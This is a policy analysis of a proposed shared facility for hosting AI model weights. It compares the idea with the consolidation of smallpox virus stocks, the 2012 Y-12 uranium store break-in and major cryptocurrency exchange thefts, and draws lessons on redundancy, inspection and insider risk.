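In 1995, the US advisers proposed delaying destruction until researchers had answered three specific questions about drugs, vaccines and animal models. If the government would not give that work enough priority to finish it within three to five years, the advisers would take that as a sign that nobody needed the research or the virus. A host could set similar conditions for deleting old models. Without such conditions, it might never delete anything, since a researcher can nearly always think of another experiment.

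### Rebuilding the virus from its sequence

Guarding the two stores matters less if someone can make the virus without stealing it. WHO acknowledged in its 1988 history of smallpox that molecular biologists could, with considerable effort, reassemble the virus from copied fragments of its DNA. WHO's experts later recommended that no laboratory outside the two stores hold fragments covering more than 20% of the genome, or pass fragments on to anyone else. But these limits apply only to physical DNA, and the complete sequence of one strain has been in a public database since the 1990s.

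Scientists have since rebuilt other viruses. In 2017 a company announced that its researchers had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox virus, from synthetic DNA. WHO noted in 2021 that one country's laboratory had reconstructed the COVID-19 virus from its sequence before that country reported its first case. Smallpox virus has a much longer genome, and Gavi's *Can an ancient virus be brought back to life?* (2026) stresses that recreating it would take deliberate laboratory work. Guards therefore still help against people who could steal a vial but could not build the virus.

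If scientists can rebuild the smallpox virus, both sides of the debate over destroying the remaining stocks have a new argument. Destruction is less final, because scientists could make the virus again in an emergency. But it also gives less protection, and the case for testing drugs against the real virus is stronger.

Closed weights can't be rebuilt from published information, as smallpox virus could be from its published genome sequence. A rival that knows a model's architecture still has to train its own model, and distillation produces only an imitation. Guarding closed weights therefore prevents more than guarding smallpox virus now does. As a model ages, a thief gains little from stealing it once anyone can download an equally capable one. A host could then move the old model to a cheaper, less secure store.

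### What gathering the virus achieved

If each of the 75 laboratories had a 1% chance of having virus stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 53%. With two such laboratories, it would be 2%. Gathering the virus might have made the two stores more tempting to thieves, but the yearly risk at each would have to reach about 31% to cancel the benefit.

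Holding more samples probably didn't make the two stores much more tempting to thieves, because a thief could grow more virus from a single vial. A collection of 450 samples is therefore not worth 450 times as much as one sample. The same would be true of a facility hosting several developers' models only if the models were close substitutes.

The bigger difference is that depositing weights in the shared facility would add a copy. The laboratories could do without their virus and gave it up, but a developer would keep the weights of a model it sells.

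Evaluators are more like the laboratories. An evaluator needs temporary access to a model, and would not need its own copy if a host could provide that access. Suppose again that each site has an independent 1% chance of theft per year.

| Who holds a given developer's weights | Number of sites | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | 1 | 1.0% |
| The developer and a host | 2 | 2.0% |
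| The developer, a host and two evaluators that kept their copies | 4 | 3.9% |
| The developer and six evaluators | 7 | 6.8% |

Six evaluators add 5.8 percentage points to the developer's risk, and a host adds one. Replacing the evaluators' copies with a single copy at the host therefore removes about five-sixths of the risk from outside access, but doesn't change the risk at the developer's own site. The host could be almost six times as likely as a single evaluator to lose the weights and still add no more risk than all six evaluators together.

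The fewer copies the host replaces, the smaller the benefit. With two evaluators, the host removes about half of the added risk, and with one it removes none. A host set up today would have few copies to replace, so the stronger argument for one is about future demand. If regulators or customers began to require white-box evaluations, evaluators might start asking for copies, and a host could make those copies unnecessary.

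Evaluators would also have to find the host good enough. South Africa gave up its virus only after it received DNA fragments that met its diagnostic needs. An evaluator whose tools didn't work at the host would have a similar reason to hold out, as UK Biobank's imaging researchers did. Giving that evaluator a fragment of the model, similar to what WHO's 20% limit allows, would be risky because part of a model may be dangerous on its own.

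Confirming that evaluators had deleted their copies would be harder than confirming that a laboratory had destroyed its virus. A witness can watch a steam steriliser destroy 177 labelled vials, but can't prove that the laboratory had no others. A witness could also watch an evaluator wipe a disk, but a perfect copy might remain in a backup, forgotten like the boxes in Bethesda. Logging every transfer would help, as would keeping the weights in enclaves from the start.

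Setting up the host before any evaluator received the weights would be safer. WHO could not do the equivalent for smallpox, because laboratories had been storing the virus for decades before anyone tried to count those laboratories.

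## The 2012 break-in at the Y-12 uranium store

WHO gathered smallpox virus to reduce the danger of an escape. The US government also wanted to save money when it gathered its weapons-grade nuclear material, because guarding it at many sites was expensive. Its central store for highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a nuclear bomb, is at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In July 2012, three protesters reached the store's outer wall, although Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year.

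### Why the government gathered its uranium

In 2007 the Department of Energy kept material usable in nuclear weapons at ten sites in eight states and planned to cut the number to five. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported some of the costs in *Securing U.S. Nuclear Material* (2007). The department expected one laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, to spend $464 million over eight years securing and storing its material. Keeping plutonium at the Hanford site in Washington State would cost more than $800 million through 2018. GAO concluded that the department could reduce or avoid many of these costs by using fewer sites.

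Progress was slow, partly because nobody was clearly in charge. After nearly two years, the committee planning the moves had drafted only two of eight plans. Neither plan specified who would be responsible for carrying it out, and officials weren't sure who had the authority to approve them.

Y-12 was also consolidating uranium storage on its own site. The uranium had been in several ageing buildings that were hard to protect against terrorists, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Completes New HEU Storage Facility At Y-12*. The new store opened in January 2010. Y-12 National Security Complex's *Ten-Year Site Plan* (2011) reports that moving the first material ahead of schedule avoided $26 million in security costs. By then Y-12 had cut its main high-security storage locations from five to three and planned to keep only one. It also planned to shrink its high-security area from 150 acres to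 about 15.

The store is a reinforced concrete building about 300 feet by 475 feet. Y-12 National Security Complex's *Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility* describes it as able to withstand 200 mph winds and the impact of a light aircraft. Outside critics agreed with consolidating the uranium but not with the design. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, cited concerns that the store and a planned processing building next to it would be less secure and more expensive than a single underground building.

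Y-12 National Security Complex's *Twenty-Five Year Site Plan* (2012) describes both buildings as "designed for security" and as a more cost-effective way to protect the uranium. The plan is dated July 2012, the month of the break-in.

### The night of 28 July

The intruders were an 82-year-old nun and two other antiwar activists (Liang, 2012, *Security Snafu*). They were Megan Rice (the nun), Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed (Oak Ridge Today, 2012). In the early hours, they cut through three fences, defaced the store and beat on its outer wall with a hammer. They did not get inside or take anything.

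The fullest public account of the break-in is the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). Several alarms went off and the guards knew immediately, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look.

The fixed camera that covered that stretch of fence had been broken for about six months, so an officer inside the store used a movable camera instead. The rules forbade this because an intruder can watch which way a movable camera is pointing and stay out of its view. The camera picked up the intruders, but the officer didn't notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking out of the gun port or window. Guards who heard the hammering took it for maintenance work, which they said often happened at night without warning. Site officials replied that the guards' employer took part in approving such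 work, and the inspector general could not reconcile the two accounts.

The first officer to arrive stayed in the car to take a phone call from a supervisor and noticed the intruders only when they walked over and surrendered. The officer did not draw a weapon, and let them wander around and take things out of their backpacks. A supervisor then arrived and secured the scene.

A second piece of equipment, which the inspector general did not identify, had failed. The inspector general concluded that, if working, it would probably have revealed the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone. Nobody knew how long it had been broken, because routine tests checked only that it was sending a signal.

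The break-in strongly suggests that Y-12 could not reliably detect intruders, but it is only weak evidence that anyone could have robbed the store. The protesters, who carried a hammer, did not test the store's doors, its inner alarms or its guards' response to an armed attack. They were also unlike typical nuclear thieves. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by Bunn and Sagan, reports that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

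### Who was supposed to notice

One contractor ran the site, including its cameras and alarms, and a different contractor supplied the guards. The guards' employer raised many concerns about a new $85 million security system. A joint working group agreed that some were significant, but the site contractor's project manager put off many of those as later enhancements. Maintenance workers had to install the new system and repair the old equipment without extra staff, so the repair backlog grew.

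Federal officials knew about the list of faults. They told the inspector general that under a new oversight system they couldn't make the contractor fix a fault if it had recorded the problem and arranged a substitute, such as sending an officer to check each alarm. Federal and contractor officials both received a daily report of broken equipment, but neither assessed the combined effect of the faults.

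Senior officials received good quarterly reports on Y-12's security, which drew on the contractors' assessments of themselves, and regarded the site as one of the best in the nuclear weapons complex. A review in May 2012 found that Y-12 was very likely to detect intruders, but it examined only the alarm system.

Consolidation itself may have contributed to the break-in. In December 2011 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that oversees Y-12, told the site to plan for less security money. It mainly cited changes in the site's footprint and better technology. The guards' employer ended nightly patrols inside buildings, reduced roving patrols and planned to cut 70 jobs. NNSA had also dropped a barrier from the plans for the new store. One official thought the building was strong enough without it, while others blamed the budget. Lower running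 costs were among the reasons for consolidating, and the government began making those savings at Y-12 while some of the equipment meant to justify them was broken.

The inspector general thought unjustified confidence in Y-12's defences might have led to complacency. After the break-in, Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical within 24 hours, began repairing all its critical equipment and added fortifications around the store. NNSA put one contractor in charge of both the guards and the equipment, and asked it to explain why it should keep its contract. The guards' employer cancelled the job cuts.

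Some security problems continued after the break-in. In a follow-up, the DOE Office of Inspector General reported that an inspector had found a copy of the guards' security test in a patrol vehicle the day before they were due to take it. POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* quotes a later official finding that the new security systems, which had cost more than $50 million, needed "extensive reengineering". GAO found that the annual reports certifying nuclear sites as secure in 2014 and 2015 were late and sometimes incomplete.

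### Sagan's warning about more guards

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In 2004, eight years before the break-in, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards can make a site less secure in three ways.

An extra guard can defeat all the others if he is an insider who helps the attackers. Sagan illustrates this kind of failure with aircraft engines. A spare engine helps if another one stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. Suppose each engine has a 10% chance of failing and, as in Sagan's example, 40% of failures destroy all the engines. A plane with one engine crashes 10% of the time. With two engines the figure falls to 8.2%, but with three it rises to 11.5%, because the added danger of fire outweighs the benefit of another spare.

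Unlike engines, people also know when they have backups, and they may make less effort because they expect a colleague to act. Sagan calls this social shirking. The third danger is that people who feel safer take bigger risks. Sagan's example is the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger in unusually cold weather. Managers believed that a second rubber seal would hold if the first failed, but the cold affected both.

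Y-12 was about to cut its guards and had not previously added too many. But its officers acted as if somebody or something else would catch an intruder, and its managers reduced patrols because they trusted the technology. Its layers of defence were also less independent than they looked. Suppose each of three fences has a 10% chance of failing to detect an intruder. If the fences fail independently, an intruder gets past all three unnoticed 0.1% of the time. If one officer handles the alarms from all three and ignores them 10% of the time, the chance rises to at least 10%.

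### How strong the effect is

Replying to Sagan in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) accepted the warning but pointed out that the result depends on how much each new guard weakens the others, which nobody had measured. In one of Sagan's examples, a single guard stops 75% of attacks, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each extra guard. The table shows the chance that at least one guard stops the attack.

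| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each multiplies effectiveness by 0.85 | Each multiplies it by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn found the multiplying versions more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, which they presumably would not do if six guards were useless. Adding guards can also make each guard more effective, since guards who expect to lose a fight may run away and a larger force is less likely to feel outgunned.

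A larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule, under which nobody does a critical job alone. If each of 50 guards has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 39%. If they work in 25 fixed pairs and a theft needs both members of a pair, the chance that at least one pair is corrupt enough to steal is about 0.25%.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a site that keeps hiring guards whenever people feel unsafe. Security got worse when the site hired guards faster than it could supervise them, because more infiltrators got in. Shirking wasted effort and made infiltration worse. Risk-taking left the site more exposed to a shared failure but did not by itself make the policy backfire. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought Sagan had overstated the drawbacks of backups.

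### Why consolidation still makes sense for uranium

None of this is much of an argument for spreading the uranium out again. The same contractors, with the same backlog of repairs, would have been guarding the older buildings, and intruders who got through the fences there would have reached weaker walls. Ten sites also need more guards than five, which means more potential insiders. Sagan compares an extra storage site to an extra engine that can catch fire but can't keep the plane flying.

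Y-12 has kept shrinking its high-security zone. In February 2026 it finished a $260 million project that cut the zone by nearly half, according to Y-12 National Security Complex's *Major construction concludes on West End Protected Area Reduction Project at Y-12*. The government expects the project to save $300 million to $500 million.

Other savings have been slow because the old buildings are still in use. GAO's *Modernizing the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025) puts the cost of the new processing building beside the store at $10.35 billion, up from an early estimate of $1.1 billion, and projects full operation in 2034. Until then, Y-12 has to keep using a building from 1945, at a cost of about $463 million. Several other old buildings that the new one was meant to replace will stay open until about 2040 or later. Developers that used a host would save even less, since they would keep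 their own stores.

### Depositors who rely on each other

Several developers would have a reason to check a research host's security, but each might leave the job to the others. Suppose an inspection costs a developer 20, and every developer loses 100 if nobody inspects. A developer storing its weights there alone would always inspect. If there are several developers and they don't coordinate, each will sometimes skip the inspection. In equilibrium, each faces a 20% chance that none of the others inspects, so its expected loss from skipping is 20, the same as the cost of inspecting.

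With two depositors, each skips inspecting 20% of the time, so the chance that nobody inspects is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. With five, each skips about 67% of the time, and the chance that nobody inspects rises to 13%. Adding depositors makes the host a more valuable target and less likely to be inspected by anyone.

Five diligent depositors could all miss a fault if they rely on the same report. Suppose each has a 50% chance of noticing a broken camera. If they inspect the site independently, at least one will notice it 97% of the time. If they all rely on one assessment by the host, which also has a 50% chance of catching the fault, their chance of learning about it is only 50%. The officials who rated Y-12 so highly were in much the same position as depositors relying on the host's assessment.

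The contract could name one developer as inspector each quarter and require it to test the equipment itself and send the results to the others. It could also make one person at the host responsible for guards, alarms, computers and repairs. It could limit temporary substitutes for broken equipment to a few days unless the inspecting developer agreed to extend them.

Developers might prefer to station their own monitors at the host permanently. That would increase the number of insiders, and the monitors might see rivals' secrets. Pairing monitors from competing developers would make theft harder, because two rivals' employees would have to conspire.

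The host would also need tests that its staff did not expect. Y-12's faults were discovered because the intruders gave themselves up, whereas someone who copied weights would try to leave unnoticed. Bunn recommends collecting evidence from mock attacks. Nuclear sites already use these, but their guards know when a test is taking place. The depositors could take turns hiring the attackers, and only the developer whose turn it was would know the date.

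## Thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges

Nobody took any uranium from Y-12, so the case can't show how thieves respond when there is more to steal. Cryptocurrency exchanges have a long record of successful thefts. An exchange is a company where customers buy and sell digital currencies such as bitcoin, and many leave their coins with it. Coins have a market price, so outsiders can work out what a thief stood to gain. Thefts also tend to become public, because coins move on a ledger that anyone can read and customers complain when they can't withdraw.

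An owner moves coins on that ledger by signing a transfer with a secret number called a private key. A thief therefore has to steal the key or get whoever controls it to sign a transfer to the thief.

### Mt. Gox

Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange, handled over 70% of all bitcoin transactions at its peak. In February 2014 it filed for bankruptcy and announced that about 850,000 bitcoins were missing. It later found 200,000 of them in an old wallet (an account that a particular key controls). The other 650,000 were worth roughly $350 million at the time.

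The coins had been disappearing for years. US prosecutors later charged two Russians with stealing them from September 2011 onwards, using access to the exchange's servers. The public ledger recorded every transfer, but the theft stayed hidden because Mt. Gox evidently failed to compare the ledger with what it owed its customers.

### How exchanges protect coins

Exchanges now combine several defences:

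- Offline storage. The exchange keeps most coins in "cold" wallets, whose keys are on devices with no internet connection. Only the coins it needs for daily withdrawals are in "hot" wallets, which are online.
- Several signatures. A wallet can require, for example, three of five managers to approve each transfer. Alternatively, an exchange can divide a single key into pieces on different machines, which sign together without any of them ever holding the whole key.
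- Splitting the holdings. The exchange spreads its coins over many wallets, so that one stolen key opens only one of them.

Splitting an exchange's systems works best when the parts share nothing, but this is expensive. *Economic Analyses of Security Investments on Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (2019) estimates that an exchange could halve its possible loss by sending half its trade through a completely independent system, which would roughly double its operating cost.

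### The shared supplier at Bybit

On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. They did so even though the coins were in a cold wallet and transfers needed several managers' signatures.

Bybit managed the wallet with software from a company called Safe, which many other firms also used. The attackers had taken over a Safe developer's computer earlier that month. They used the developer's access to alter the web page where Safe's customers reviewed transfers, targeting the change so that it affected only Bybit. When Bybit's managers next moved coins from the cold wallet to a more accessible one, the page showed an ordinary transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

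The managers' keys never leaked. Requiring several signatures protects against one corrupt or careless manager, but here all the managers relied on the same page to see what they were signing. More signatories would have helped only if some of them had checked the transfer with different software.

The cold wallet was vulnerable because Bybit occasionally had to use it. A research host could keep models offline between experiments, but it would have to load them eventually, and an attacker could wait for that moment. The host could also require two people to approve every release of data, or of a key that unlocks the weights. The two should check the request with separate tools, ideally from separate suppliers.

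### Five months of preparation at Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group it also holds responsible for the Bybit theft (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies involvement.

The company's own findings, Binance (2026), and AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) describe the preparation:

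1. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets searched online for a programming tool and downloaded a version that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords. But the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets.
2. In September, the attackers posed as an employer and interviewed a second engineer, who met the "chief executive" of an invented company by video and downloaded malicious code.
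3. On 20 October, they used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet engineers, including the one they had tricked in June.
4. On 29 October, they used one of those computers to reach the internal service that signs transfers, bypassing the normal withdrawal process.

The attackers then took 233 million XRP, another digital currency, from five hot wallets in four minutes. The separate wallets gave little protection because the attackers could get transfers signed for all of them.

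An internal alert went off and Binance suspended withdrawals, but the losses continued. The attackers had used the signing service to give their own program permission to move coins out of one wallet. That permission was stored on the Ethereum network, so shutting down Binance's systems didn't cancel it. The last unauthorised transfer went through nearly four hours after the first.

Binance had divided that wallet's key into pieces. This didn't stop the attackers, who didn't need to steal the key because they controlled a service that could request signatures. Dividing the key also slowed the response, because nobody had the complete key needed to cancel the permission, and the team had to devise a special procedure. A host that divided the keys to its models among several organisations should therefore rehearse an emergency shutdown.

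These findings may change. In its *Security Incident Update*, published within hours of the theft, Binance said it suspected a single engineer's laptop, but it later found other points of entry. The attackers' tools also destroyed some of the evidence.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers Binance's own AI tool the only new element of the hack. The other steps were familiar tricks that needed no AI. A host would probably give its staff and visiting researchers AI assistants too, and an assistant with broad permissions could help an intruder get from an ordinary computer to one that can reach the weights.

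Segal also points out that an employee who picks up malicious code in a job interview has a reason to keep quiet, since reporting it means admitting to the job search. Segal had no information on whether this happened at Binance. Segal advises promising in advance not to punish people who report such mistakes, and running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine (a simulated computer that is deleted after use). Both measures would suit a host, since visiting researchers would bring it a lot of unfamiliar code.

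### Do attackers try harder for a bigger prize?

Binance was the richest target in its industry, and the attackers spent almost five months on the attempt. Binance also reports stopping 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026. Even a defence with a 98% chance of stopping each attempt would have a 69% chance of failing at least once in 58 independent attempts.

*Economic Analyses of Security Investments on Cryptocurrency Exchanges* cites earlier work that found a strong positive correlation between an exchange's trading volume and whether it had a security breach. Part of the correlation may exist because small exchanges tended to close sooner, leaving less time for anyone to rob them. Large exchanges may also find it harder to hide a breach. But attacks on Mt. Gox became more frequent when bitcoin's price and trading volume jumped in spring 2013. Although these attacks aimed to knock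 the exchange offline rather than steal from it, they suggest that attackers notice when a target becomes more valuable.

Greig reports that the average loss in a North Korean attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026, but the $6.3 billion Binance theft could explain the whole increase if the 2026 figure includes it. For example, 40 attacks averaging $185 million would total $7.4 billion. Without Binance, the other 39 would average only $28 million.

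The attackers also went after smaller targets. The FBI says that TraderTraitor stole nearly $300 million from the crypto company KelpDAO in April 2026, and in October the exchange Bitget accused North Korean hackers of taking more than $387 million. A facility holding several developers' weights would therefore not necessarily draw thieves away from the developers themselves.

Preparation time isn't closely related to the amount stolen either. Attackers stole $1.5 billion from Bybit less than three weeks after taking over the Safe developer's computer. Preparation for the smaller Binance theft took months longer, but those attackers may have needed more attempts to find a way in, and some of the work on Bybit may have happened before the first known intrusion.

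The earlier contest model, in which attackers spend the amount that maximises their profit, fits the Binance case badly. Suppose 50 people worked on the theft for five months at an annual cost of $200,000 each, about $4 million in total, and the attackers expected to keep $2 billion after other companies froze some of the coins and money launderers took their share. The model predicts spending of $4 million only if Binance's defence was worth either about $8,000 or almost $2 billion. Binance's real security spending was presumably between those figures, and the model predicts a far more expensive attack in that range.

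One explanation is that skilled hackers are scarce, and a thief who spends ten times as much doesn't find a weakness ten times faster. If so, pooling five developers' weights might attract a state's best team without attracting five times the effort. The calculations that held the attackers' effort fixed may be more accurate for the most capable thieves, who would already be trying hard to steal from a single developer.

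### The exchanges nobody robbed

A list of famous thefts overstates the risk of leaving coins with an exchange because it omits the exchanges that were never robbed. *Revisiting the Risks of Bitcoin Currency Exchange Closure*, by Moore, Christin and Szurdi, covers 80 exchanges that opened between 2010 and 2015, including those that were never breached. Of these, 25, or nearly a third, suffered security breaches, and 38 closed, some for reasons other than a breach, including fraud by their owners. The breach rate is high, but the study covers the industry's early years, before most exchanges had professional security teams.

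Customers also need to know how much a theft takes. The table gives some losses as a share of what the exchange held.

| Exchange | Date | Amount stolen | Approximate share of holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mt. Gox | Disclosed February 2014 | 650,000 bitcoins | 76% of what it should have held |
| Poloniex | March 2014 | Not given here | 12.3% of its bitcoins |
| Bitfinex | August 2016 | 120,000 bitcoins | 36% of customers' assets |
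| Bybit | February 2025 | $1.5 billion | Under 10% |
| Binance | October 2026 | $6.34 billion | 3.7% |

*A Survey on Security and Privacy Issues of Bitcoin* (2017) gives the Poloniex share and the Bitfinex amount. Binance's share is based on the $171 billion in total assets reported in CBS News' *Binance customers withdraw more than $4.6 billion after crypto heist*. The two recent thefts were the largest in dollars but took the smallest shares, presumably because these exchanges kept most of their coins beyond the attackers' reach. But five exchanges are too few to establish a trend.

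A large exchange can be robbed more often than a small one and still be safer for each customer if each theft takes a small enough share of its coins. Suppose a large exchange has a 5% chance of a theft each year and loses 4% of its coins when one happens. It loses an average of 0.2% of its coins a year. A small exchange with a 2% yearly chance of a theft that takes half its coins loses an average of 1% a year.

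*Economic Analyses of Security Investments on Cryptocurrency Exchanges* assumes that the chance of a breach is proportional to an exchange's volume, and that the amount exposed is proportional to volume divided by security spending. If three equal exchanges merge and combine their security budgets, the chance of a breach is three times that of each separate exchange, but the amount exposed stays the same. The expected loss therefore equals the total for the three separate exchanges. If the merged exchange cuts the combined security budget, the expected loss rises. This result depends largely on the assumption that the chance of a breach is proportional to volume, which a correlation between volume and breaches doesn't prove.

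Many customers could keep their own coins instead, but nobody has a complete count of how often people who do so lose them. They forget passwords, throw away old computers and fall for scams, and few of them make it public. Even a complete record of thefts from exchanges would therefore not show whether leaving coins with an exchange is riskier. Comparing a host with the developers' own sites has the same problem, because a theft of weights from a developer could also stay secret.

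### Where coins differ from weights

Binance noticed the theft within minutes because coins were leaving its wallets, and any exchange can look for thefts by checking its balances. Copying weights removes nothing, so a developer or host can't detect it by looking for something missing.

Some stolen coins can also be recovered, whereas no company can block a stolen copy of a model. Binance reports that it and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, 45% of the total. Much of this was in stablecoins, whose issuers keep the price at about a dollar and can block particular accounts. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the rival companies Tether, Circle and Coinbase helped to freeze the stablecoins.

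Binance replaced almost all of the missing coins within two days and promised to cover the whole loss. Bitcoins are interchangeable, so an exchange with large enough reserves can undo the harm to its customers. After Binance reopened, net withdrawals were only 2.1% of its assets. Mt. Gox couldn't repay its customers, who waited about ten years to get even part of their coins back. A host's insurer could pay a developer for stolen weights, but the payment would not make them secret again or protect anyone from what the thief did with them.

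A second billion dollars in stolen cryptocurrency buys about as much as the first, but a second stolen AI model adds less because rival models partly duplicate each other. Record thefts from exchanges may therefore lead to overestimates of how much more attractive to thieves a shared facility would become with each added model.

Coins are also much easier to move than weights. A signed transfer is a tiny message whatever the amount, so the limits on outgoing data that would slow a thief of weights would not protect an exchange. A research host could disconnect from the internet, but an exchange can't because it has to answer withdrawal requests at all hours. The attackers at Binance needed only minutes of access to the signing service, but a thief who got equally far inside a well-isolated host would still have to get the weights out.
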